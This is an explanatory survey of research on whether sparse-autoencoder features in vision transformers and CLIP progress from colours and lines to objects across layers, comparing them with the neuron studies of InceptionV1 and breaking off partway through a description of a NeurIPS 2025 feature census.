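# Layer-by-layer feature hierarchies in sparse dictionaries of vision transformers and CLIP

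## Vision transformers, CLIP and sparse dictionaries

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each patch, and updates those vectors layer by layer. To find out what the vectors represent at a given layer, researchers often train a sparse dictionary on them. The dictionary is a large set of directions, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a shade of green, a curve or a dog's nose. Older convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 detect edges and textures in their early layers and objects in their late ones. Researchers disagree about how far the dictionaries of vision transformers repeat this order, which is called the depth progression. Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions.

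### One image through a ViT-B/16

The usual example is the ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each pixel has three colour values, so one patch amounts to 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into another 768 numbers, the patch token. (The match is a coincidence of the Base size. ViT-Large makes 1,024 numbers out of the same patch.)

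The network places a CLS token, short for "class", in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, takes in information from the whole image as it passes through the layers, and supplies the output at the end. The network also adds a position embedding to each of the 197 tokens before the first layer, a learned vector for that token's place in the sequence. These embeddings hold no information about the image's layout before training, so the network has to learn, for example, that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

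Twelve layers follow, each with two blocks. In the attention block, every token takes in a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on what the tokens currently hold. Twelve such mixes, called heads, run side by side. Attention is the only step at which information passes from one patch to another. The feed-forward block then works on each token alone: it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and brings the result back to 768. Both blocks add their output to the token instead of replacing it:

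$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ stands for the 197 token vectors after layer $\ell$, MSA for attention, MLP for the feed-forward block, and LN for a step that rescales each vector before it enters either block. When the two equations are expanded, a token's final vector is its starting vector plus 24 updates, two from each layer. This running sum is the residual stream. It has the same width at every depth, so researchers can extract and study the vectors after any layer. An early block's contribution stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, so a late layer can still hold colour information that an early layer added.

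### CLIP and the other training objectives

The architecture alone does not settle what the vectors come to hold, and researchers have trained it on quite different tasks. For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. They trained two networks jointly, an image encoder (a ViT in some versions, a convolutional network in others) and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a single vector, and a linear map brings both vectors into one shared space. The similarity of an image $I$ and a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

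$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. A batch allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a caption, of which only $N$ are right. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\beta$ for a learned scale. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\beta s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\beta s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_{ji}}}\right]$$

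The first term measures how well the model picks out each image's caption from all the captions in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks out each caption's image from all the images. Lowering the loss draws matching vectors together and pushes the vectors in the other $N^2 - N$ pairings apart. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but learning was slow. They then tried a simpler version that predicted only which words occur, and switching from that to matching whole captions made learning about four times as efficient.

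The trained model can classify pictures without further training. One writes a sentence for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", encodes the sentences, and picks the one whose vector is most similar to that of the image. In the ViT versions, the image vector is the CLS token after the last layer, multiplied by a projection matrix, so the last layer's patch tokens do not affect the score.

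Three other training objectives recur in the literature. A supervised ViT learns to pick the right label for each image from a fixed list. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trains a student network to match a teacher, which is a slow-moving average of the student. The student has to match the teacher's output across different crops of one image and on patches that only the teacher receives. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides 75 per cent of an image's patches and trains a network to rebuild their pixels from the rest.

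### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Looking at which images activate each neuron, a single coordinate of a layer's vectors, often fails to explain the layer because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If most features are absent from most inputs, the small overlaps between directions rarely do harm, and a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

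Their simplest demonstration gave a model five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the model kept all five and spread them out like the corners of a pentagon, so they could not each have their own coordinate. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues by counting that if $n$ neurons react to far more than $n$ features, the average neuron must respond to more than one.

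Elhage and colleagues point out that nothing in the construction of the residual stream favours its coordinate axes. One could apply an invertible linear map to the whole space and undo it in the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically with entirely different coordinates. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, so researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead.

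A sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries out that search. It is a small separate network which researchers train on vectors saved from one layer, while the ViT itself stays fixed. The variant most relevant here is the TopK autoencoder of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who developed it for language models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies it layer by layer to a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. For a token vector $x$, the encoder and decoder are

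$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and computes one score per feature. The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The full set of columns is the dictionary, and it is usually much larger than the space it describes: for *Prisma* (2025), a software toolkit, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues trained dictionaries of 49,152 features on 768-dimensional vectors. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

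$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

In practice the loss needs a second term, because features tend to die, meaning that they stop firing altogether. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90 per cent of features. They added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. An older type of SAE has no TopK step. Instead, it sets negative scores to zero and penalises the sum of the activations, which has the drawback of shrinking every activation towards zero.

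None of these losses includes a term that rewards meaningful features. Researchers hope that people will be able to recognise the parts if each vector is rebuilt from only a few of them, but *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability".

### L0, FVU and a worked example

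Two numbers describe how well a dictionary does its job. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. In a TopK autoencoder $k$ fixes it in advance; in the older type one has to measure it afterwards. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the vector that the reconstruction misses:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses this definition. Gao and colleagues instead divide by the error of always predicting the average activation. That divisor is smaller whenever the average is not zero, so the same dictionary scores worse on their scale, and values from different papers are not always comparable.

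Suppose a token has only two coordinates, $x = (3,\ 4.5)$, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: "green" at (1, 0), "round" at (0, 1) and "apple" at (0.6, 0.8). The offset is zero, and the encoder scores each feature by multiplying its direction with $x$, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. Green scores 3, round scores 4.5, and apple scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4. With $k$ = 1, the encoder keeps only apple, and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09 and the squared length of $x$ is 29.25, so the FVU is about 0.003 at an L0 of 1.

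Three parts green plus 4.5 parts round also gives $x$ exactly, with an FVU of zero and an L0 of 2. The reconstruction therefore cannot show whether the network stored an apple or something green and something round, but a tight limit on active features favours a single apple feature. Bussmann and colleagues describe the same pressure in real dictionaries, which may learn "red triangle" as one feature even where the model represents "red" and "triangle" independently.

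Real vectors need far more than one or two features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepts only dictionaries with an FVU below 0.15. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an FVU below 0.1 on CLIP with 20 per cent of the features active. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used the older type of autoencoder on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and measured L0 values of 300 to 700 on patch tokens. Several hundred features is a small share of the dictionary, but it is not a short description of a vector of 768 numbers. Forcing the number down has not eliminated polysemantic features, which still appeared in the *Prisma* dictionaries with $k$ at 64 and 128.

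### How a feature gets its meaning

Each feature in a trained dictionary is a direction without a label. To interpret one, researchers run a large set of images through the ViT and the autoencoder, record how strongly the feature fires on each token, and collect the images or patches where it fires most strongly. A person then writes down what these top-activating examples have in common. Joseph and colleagues found that in CLIP, the top images for single neurons were a mixture, while those for selected SAE features showed blond hair, water backgrounds, or writing.

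How easy a feature is to interpret depends partly on what the rater is shown. An early-layer feature may fire on only one of an image's 196 patches, so the whole image gives little clue to what activated it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore shows the patches that activate a feature most strongly next to the images that do, along with each image's class. The paper also reports a blind test in which its authors rated 640 displays per layer, some of neurons and some of features, as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen people without training in the field did the same. Both groups found features clearly easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. This supports the use of dictionaries, although a rater's sense of having understood a feature is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of when it will fire.

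Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" was far too broad, but it earned a high score under a common automated test because it covered every case in which the feature fired. Top-activating examples carry a similar risk because they show where a feature is strongest but omit its weaker responses and the similar images on which it does not fire.

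Once enough features have labels, researchers can sort them into types such as colour, line, texture and object, and plot the share of each type in each layer. This plot is a depth profile, the main form of evidence about how features change with depth.

### The question and four views of it

"Hierarchy" has two meanings in this literature. One is the depth progression, an order across layers, which researchers study by training a separate dictionary at each layer and comparing them. The other is an order from general to specific concepts within one layer's dictionary. The Matryoshka autoencoders of Bussmann and colleagues encourage this second kind by making a small dictionary, nested in a larger one, reconstruct the input on its own. On visual data, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) that active specific features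 often suppress the general features above them, which weakens such hierarchies.

There are four compatible views on whether dictionaries from successive layers of a ViT or a CLIP image encoder progress from edges and colours to objects, as the neurons of InceptionV1 do. The first is that they do, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports. The second is that transformers organise depth in their own way; *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) links one of its results to the idea that ViTs learn "less strictly hierarchical and more globally-integrated features" than convolutional networks. The third is that the training objective determines what the deep layers represent. For instance, Oquab and colleagues argue that captions limit what a network retains about an image, and He and colleagues argue that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction.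 The fourth is that the order comes partly from the method, since it depends on which features a dictionary picks out and how people label them. The study cited for the first view gives this one some support by acknowledging that its manual labelling "inherently involves subjectivity".

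## The order found in InceptionV1, and why a transformer need not repeat it

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that Google introduced in 2014 to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 classes. A convolutional layer slides a small window across its input and applies the same weights at every position. Its output is a grid of vectors, and each neuron is one detector repeated across the whole grid. Chris Olah and various colleagues spent several years studying this network neuron by neuron, and their account is the usual reference for how features change with depth.

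*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a way to find out what a neuron responds to. Researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to make the neuron fire more strongly. Without constraints, this produces a meaningless fine-grained pattern, so they shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly between steps. They then compare the result with photographs that activate the neuron.

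### The first five layers

The group then sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families by hand. The layers conv2d0 and conv2d1 have 64 neurons each, conv2d2 has 192, mixed3a has 256 and mixed3b has 480.

In conv2d0, 85 per cent of the neurons detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the work. The line detectors are Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one angle and one position. Most come in pairs with opposite signs, one for light-to-dark edges and one for dark-to-light. Neurons in conv2d1 add these pairs together to form "complex Gabors", which respond to an edge whichever side is darker and tolerate small shifts in its position.

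Shapes first appear in conv2d2, where about a quarter of the neurons respond to a single longer line and others to tiny curves, corners and textures. Only one detects a very small circle. Mixed3a is more varied, with detectors for proper curves, triangles, small circles and eyes. Some of its neurons detect the absence of colour through negative weights from almost every colour neuron before them. Others are high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of their window and a smooth area on the other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did not expect to find this family (*Zoom In*, 2020). They think it helps the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

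Mixed3b combines these and other cues into detectors for object boundaries. It also contains detectors for spirals, parting fur and, crudely, very small heads, alongside plain colour neurons like those two layers earlier. So the mixture of feature types changes with depth, but the types overlap a good deal even across five layers.

The families are partly a matter of convenience. Researchers studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes, and many neurons in mixed3b fit no family because they respond to something more complex than simple patterns but not yet specific to any object. An automated labelling method also erred here by matching one neuron to cats when, on inspection, it responded to whiskers pointing left.

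### Curve detectors

The group tested curve detectors harder than any other family. Few researchers disputed that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears or faces, and curves lie in between. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten of these neurons in mixed3b. Each responds to curves in one orientation across a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness hardly affect its response.

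Many of the images that most strongly activate one of the ten neurons are of clocks, so a person who saw only those images might call it a clock detector. One of the paper's authors labelled more than 800 images, sampled from across the neuron's whole activation range, without seeing how strongly it had fired on each. The images that activated it strongly were reliably of curves, while the far more common weak activations came from a much more mixed set. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output when images were weighted by activation strength. The paper attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, partly because closer inspection of the "unrelated" images often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed.

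In a cleaner test, the researchers drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius and measured each neuron's response in standard deviations from its average on photographs. Some of these simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above that average. To compare a whole family of neurons at once, the researchers plotted radial tuning curves, in which the angle shows the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre shows the strength of the response. Each neuron's plot forms a petal pointing towards the orientation that excites it most, and the petals of a complete family fill the circle.

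Curve neurons occur in four successive layers, and their responses differ from layer to layer. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, a neuron also responds weakly to curves facing the opposite way. In mixed3b, this weak response is gone. In the next layer, mixed4a, the curve neurons are better described by the objects they detect. For example, one that seems to respond to upward curves at several angles actually detects the rims of cups and pans seen from the side. *Curve Detectors* calls mixed4a the transition at which the choice between "shape" and "object" becomes a judgement call.

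The weights explain how the mixed3b neurons work. A neuron $j$ at grid position $p$ computes

$$a_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} W_{ji}(\delta)\, a_i(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $i$ runs over the neurons of the previous layer, $\delta$ over the 25 offsets in a 5 × 5 window, and $b_j$ is a constant. (InceptionV1 actually does this in two steps, and the group multiplied the two sets of weights together.) Take $i$ to be an early curve detector in mixed3a with the same orientation as $j$. Olah and colleagues found that the positive values among the 25 weights are themselves arranged in an arc. At each point along the arc, a small curve running in the right direction raises the response. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. Line detectors contribute in addition to the early curves.

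If this reading of the weights is right, a person should be able to write such weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports doing so, with artificial neurons that approximate the responses of the trained ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a label on a set of pictures, and few features in any network have comparable support. The group also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, all convolutional networks.

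### Sparse autoencoders on the same layers

The radial plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no neuron responds to curves of that orientation. One reason is that the layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations and cover part of the missing range. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, suspected that superposition was a cause and trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. These autoencoders are of the older, penalty-based type and have two to eight times as many features as the neurons they describe. In mixed3a and mixed3b, which consist of parallel branches with different window sizes, they cover only one branch each. This restriction was sensible for curves, since Dynamically Typed reports that all 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b are in its 5 × 5 branch.

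The dictionary for mixed3b contained features that closely matched the known curve neurons, and new ones that filled several of the gaps. A double curve neuron split into three features: a left curve, a right curve and a leftover double curve. Gorton thought the leftover double curve might be a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double curve's maximum activation fell and the two single curves grew correspondingly stronger.

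Other neurons split into separate features in similar ways. A conv2d1 neuron left unclassified in the original census combines brightness gradients at various angles with colour contrast and complex Gabors. A mixed3b neuron that responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Gorton checked examples from ten levels of activation instead of only the top ones, so these descriptions are less prone to the clock problem.

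The features are of the same general kinds as the neurons in the same layers; for example, the change of method did not reveal dog detectors in conv2d1. But Gorton presents selected examples without a count by type, and says that the paper does not systematically defend the wider trend. The paper does show that the census of neurons was incomplete even for the best-studied family in the network, so a dictionary-based depth profile of a ViT and a neuron-based one of InceptionV1 differ in method as well as in architecture.

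### Parts, objects and texture

The census stops at mixed3b. For later layers, the group described individual neurons and circuits without giving shares, and these are the usual examples of object features appearing late. In one circuit spanning four layers, separate sets of neurons detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two sets inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

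Olah and colleagues found that the car detector in mixed4c disappears in the next layer, where the network spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is an early example of the superposition that Elhage and colleagues later modelled. A count of car neurons would show one in mixed4c and none in the next layer, even though the information is still there. A good dictionary would recover the car as a direction in both layers.

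Some apparent object detectors are also misleading. The picture generated for one neuron in mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. *Feature Visualization* then generated several pictures for the neuron at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of these had no eyes, but they all showed fur. The photographs that activate the neuron include one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

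In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that many people believed such networks detected only texture. Olah and colleagues disagreed, but conceded that the field lacked clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object. Their dog-head circuit is a good argument against the texture-only view, because some of its neurons respond to a head with a neck only if the head is on the correct side, so a jumble of fur, eyes and snout would not activate them.

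*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two architectures on this point by filtering the fine detail out of ImageNet test images. Accuracy dropped sharply for ResNets, a later family of convolutional networks, and much less for ViTs. The filter also removes sharp outlines, so the test measures dependence on fine detail in general, not just texture. Still, "objects late" was never a perfectly accurate description of convolutional networks, so a ViT that departs from it somewhat may match what InceptionV1 does.

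### How far a convolutional unit can see

A neuron cannot detect a pattern that does not fit into the part of the image it receives. The width of that part, the receptive field, follows from the window size $k$ and the stride $s$ (how far the window moves at each step) of every operation up to that point. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the formula:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

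InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, has a 7 × 7 window and a stride of 2, so each unit covers 7 pixels in each direction. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, again with a stride of 2. Its inputs are 2 pixels apart, so it adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of 11. The conv2d1 window has size 1 and adds nothing. The inputs to conv2d2 are 4 pixels apart, so its 3 × 3 window adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels, for a total of 19. A second pooling step increases the total to 27 and the spacing to 8 pixels, after which each 5 × 5 window adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels.

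| Layer | Widest view, in pixels | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Some of what its neurons detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7 | 0.1% | edges, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 11 × 11 | 0.2% | edges regardless of which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 19 × 19 | 0.7% | lines, corners, tiny curves |
| mixed3a | 59 × 59 | 7% | curves, small circles, eyes |
| mixed3b | 91 × 91 | 17% | boundaries, spirals, very small heads |
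| mixed4a | 171 × 171 | 58% | rims of cups, dog-like fur |

A dog's head that fills half the width of the image is 112 pixels wide. This is wider than the receptive field of any unit in mixed3b, which is consistent with the head detectors there being crude and responding to very small heads. In the next layer, mixed4a, the receptive field is large enough to cover the whole head. By mixed4b, the formula gives a receptive field of 235 pixels, which is wider than the image.

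So the architecture rules out large objects in the first few layers. Objects appear in the late layers because the training task rewards telling a hundred breeds of dog apart, not because the architecture requires them. The first layer is also limited by how little each unit computes. A unit there takes one weighted sum of pixels and sets negative results to zero, which is enough to detect an edge. Recognising a dog in any pose and any light takes several steps of computation, so a first-layer unit could not do it even if its window covered the entire image.

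### What a transformer can see

A ViT-B/16 starts with 16 × 16 patches, slightly smaller than the receptive field of conv2d2. The step from pixels to patch tokens is again a single weighted sum, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that its main components look like plausible building blocks for the fine structure inside a patch. The first attention block lets every token draw on all 196 patches, so the receptive field can widen from 16 pixels to 224 in one layer.

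Attention can imitate a convolution if the heads learn to attend to fixed neighbours, but *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that it doesn't have to. A ViT is therefore free of the first limit but still subject to the second, so if its features still run from edges to objects, a narrow window cannot be the reason. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports that the neurons of several ViTs do show roughly this order, although they "could therefore in principle learn complex features already in early layers".

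Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, conclude instead from their visualisations that the embeddings at level 0 already carry rich semantic detail, unlike those of convolutional networks. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because a set of vectors can preserve all the information needed to recognise a dog without any single feature that represents "dog".

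### Early global attention and more uniform layers

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) gave the first detailed account of whether ViTs use their freedom. They compared four ViTs with two ResNets, mostly using versions trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal dataset of about 300 million images. They measured how far across the image each attention head attends, weighting distances by the attention weights and averaging over 5,000 examples. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others across the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads attended globally.

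Whether the early heads learned to attend locally depended on the amount of training data. When the larger ViTs were trained only on ImageNet, which has far fewer images, their early layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. Raghu and colleagues infer that local information matters early in any architecture, and that a ViT has to learn from data what a convolutional network has built in. They also compared the outputs of subsets of first-layer heads with the early layers of a ResNet. The further the heads attended, the less their output resembled those layers.

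For such comparisons they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). One feeds the same images to two layers and, for each layer, makes a table $K$ or $L$ of how similar every pair of images looks to it. CKA measures how well the tables agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Identical tables give a CKA of 1. Because the tables record similarities between images, not neurons, CKA can compare layers that have different widths or come from different networks.

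CKA showed that layers were much more alike from bottom to top in a ViT than in a ResNet, where they formed distinct stages with little similarity between low and high layers. The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The remaining ViT layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet, probably because they mainly work on the CLS token. This suggests that a ViT does the equivalent of a ResNet's early processing in fewer layers, so an edge-to-object order in a ViT could be compressed towards the input.

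Much of the uniformity comes from the residual stream. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs in which one layer lacked skip connections, which carry a block's input past it and add it to the output. The layers before that point no longer resembled the layers after it, and accuracy dropped by 4 per cent when the layer was in the middle. ResNets have skip connections too, but in ViTs the carried-over part is much larger relative to what each block adds. Blocks in the first half of a ViT mostly change the patch tokens, while those in the second half mostly change the CLS token.

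The paper also measured effective receptive fields, which show how strongly the vector at the centre of the grid depends on each pixel. These fields stayed local and grew gradually in ResNets. They were larger from the start in ViTs and became much more global about halfway through the network, though each token still depended heavily on its own patch.

These results don't identify the features in each layer. CKA reduces the comparison of two whole layers to one number, as Raghu and colleagues acknowledge, and a high value is compatible with new object features appearing alongside old colour features that the residual stream has carried forward. A network can therefore have relatively uniform layers and still represent edges before objects.

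### Pictures of ViT neurons

Ghiasi and colleagues looked at the features directly, with the same basic method that Olah's group had applied to InceptionV1. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, they searched for the image $x$ that maximises the neuron's activation summed over all patches $p$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_p \big(f_{l,i}(x)\big)_p$$

In practice they averaged this over randomly shifted, recoloured and noisy copies of the image and added a term to keep neighbouring pixels similar. They ran the method on 38 models.

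In a ViT-B/32, the pictures progressed from edges and textures through parts to whole objects, which the paper describes as the same progression as in convolutional networks. The neurons also stayed surprisingly local. One in layer 5 responded to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, it fired on the patches with pebbles and not on the lizard. Even a first-layer neuron in a ViT could respond to the whole image, so the network must have learned to keep information in place.

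The exception was the last layer, where a shopping-cart neuron fired almost evenly across the picture. To test whether the final layer spreads information to every token, the researchers applied the classifier that normally reads the CLS token to single patch tokens, with no retraining. It was right 75.75 per cent of the time on average, against 84.20 per cent for the intact model. This contradicts Raghu and colleagues, who found that patch tokens keep their spatial information through the last layer unless the model trains with averaged patch tokens instead of a CLS token. The two groups used different trained models and different tests, but it is still worth checking in any last-layer dictionary whether an object feature that fires on a patch reflects the whole image.

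CLIP's neurons looked different from those of the supervised ViTs. One in layer 10 responded to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, which share a theme but few visual properties. Another responded to disco balls, loudspeakers and record players. One neuron as early as layer 5 fired on images that placed separate pictures side by side, perhaps because captions for such images contain phrases like "before and after".

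The evidence for the progression is a set of chosen pictures, with no count of how many neurons of each type a layer contains. It also comes only from the 3,072 neurons inside each feed-forward block. Pictures for the 768-number vectors that enter the attention blocks were roughly meaningful in early layers and became harder to interpret with depth. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that these vectors hold more than 768 features, entangled with one another.

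## The case that the same order appears in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which a group at Yonsei University presented at NeurIPS 2025, is the main evidence that vision transformers repeat the order found in convolutional networks. It counts the features in sparse dictionaries by type, a count that Ghiasi and colleagues did not have for neurons.

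The argument depends on the fact that a ViT's early layers can use information from distant parts of the image. If its features still progress from colours and lines to objects, whether it trained on labels, captions or neither, the cause is probably something that all these networks share. The most likely candidates are the statistics of photographs and the number of steps needed to recognise a complex object. The Yonsei group connects its results to the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks learn similar features and compute them in similar ways.

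### Models and dictionaries in the census

The group studied a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14, whose patches are 14 pixels wide. All three are Base models with 12 layers, so depth and width cannot explain differences between them. The DINOv2 model also has register tokens, which are extra tokens where the network can store information about the whole image. They ran ImageNet's training images through each network, saved every token from the residual stream, and trained a separate TopK autoencoder for each layer.

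There are no agreed values for the size of a ViT dictionary or for the number of active features, so the group tried many combinations. It then fitted a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for language models, which predicts the reconstruction loss from the number of features $f$ and the number active at once, $k$:

$$L(f,k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_f \log f + \gamma \log k \log f\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \log k\big)$$

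The Greek letters are constants fitted separately for each layer. The first term falls as the dictionary grows, and the second, which depends only on $k$, is the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. The formula explained at least 99 per cent of the variance in every layer of every model. For each layer, the group then chose a dictionary with an FVU below 0.15.

This common ceiling makes the layers easier to compare. If every layer used the same dictionary size and the same $k$, the layers that are hardest to reconstruct would get the worst dictionaries, and their features might look vague for that reason alone. The drawback is that the dictionaries differ in size from layer to layer.

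The fits also give a result that does not depend on labels. Deeper layers generally need more active features or a larger dictionary to reach an FVU of 0.15, although the last two layers need fewer features. The group takes the general trend as a sign that deeper layers encode more complex information. But that information need not be more abstract, because a layer that kept all its colour features and added some object features would also be harder to reconstruct.

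*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports 6.6 thousand annotated features across three models, with 200 per layer. That works out to 11 layers per model, not 12. The feature labels also run from L0 to L10, and the paper refers to L10 as the final layer. The annotated set therefore appears to leave out the output of the twelfth layer, where Ghiasi and colleagues found object neurons that fired almost evenly across the picture.

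### Eleven categories

The annotators interpreted each feature using its top-activating examples and a "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step directly to the feature to show which classes it makes more likely. They grouped similar features and checked one another's interpretations over several rounds. They used the following categories.

| Category | When a feature belongs to it |
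|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line appears within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle or a rectangle, appears within a patch |
| Colour | The patches share a colour, an abrupt change of colour or some other colour property |
| Texture | A texture or pattern repeats |
| Semantic | The images share a high-level concept, including one that is hard to put into a single word |
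| Object | The feature picks out a concrete thing, such as sky, ground, a dog or a dog's nose |
| Background | The feature covers everything except the main object |
| Positional | The feature picks out a fixed place in the image, whatever the image shows |
| Miscellaneous | The patches clearly look alike, but in a way that fits none of the categories above |
| Polysemantic | Several separate groups of patches or images each show something different |
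| Uninterpretable | The patches and images have nothing recognisable in common |

The first four categories roughly match the families that Olah's group found in the early layers of InceptionV1, and "semantic" and "object" match what the group found in later layers. But the scheme is coarser than theirs. A dog's nose and a whole dog both count as objects, so the shares cannot show whether parts come before wholes, which is a large part of the classic account. Sky and ground also count as objects, although a feature could detect either from colour and texture alone. Curves belong to "line", and both "line" and "shape" cover only what fits inside one patch, so a detector for a circle that spans nine patches would have to go into another category.

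### The depth profile

In the supervised ViT, low-level features such as colours and lines are typical of the early layers, and objects and other high-level concepts become more prominent in the later ones. The group describes this as a general progression and does not claim sharp boundaries between the types. The paper's appendix reports similar patterns in the category shares for DINOv2 and CLIP.

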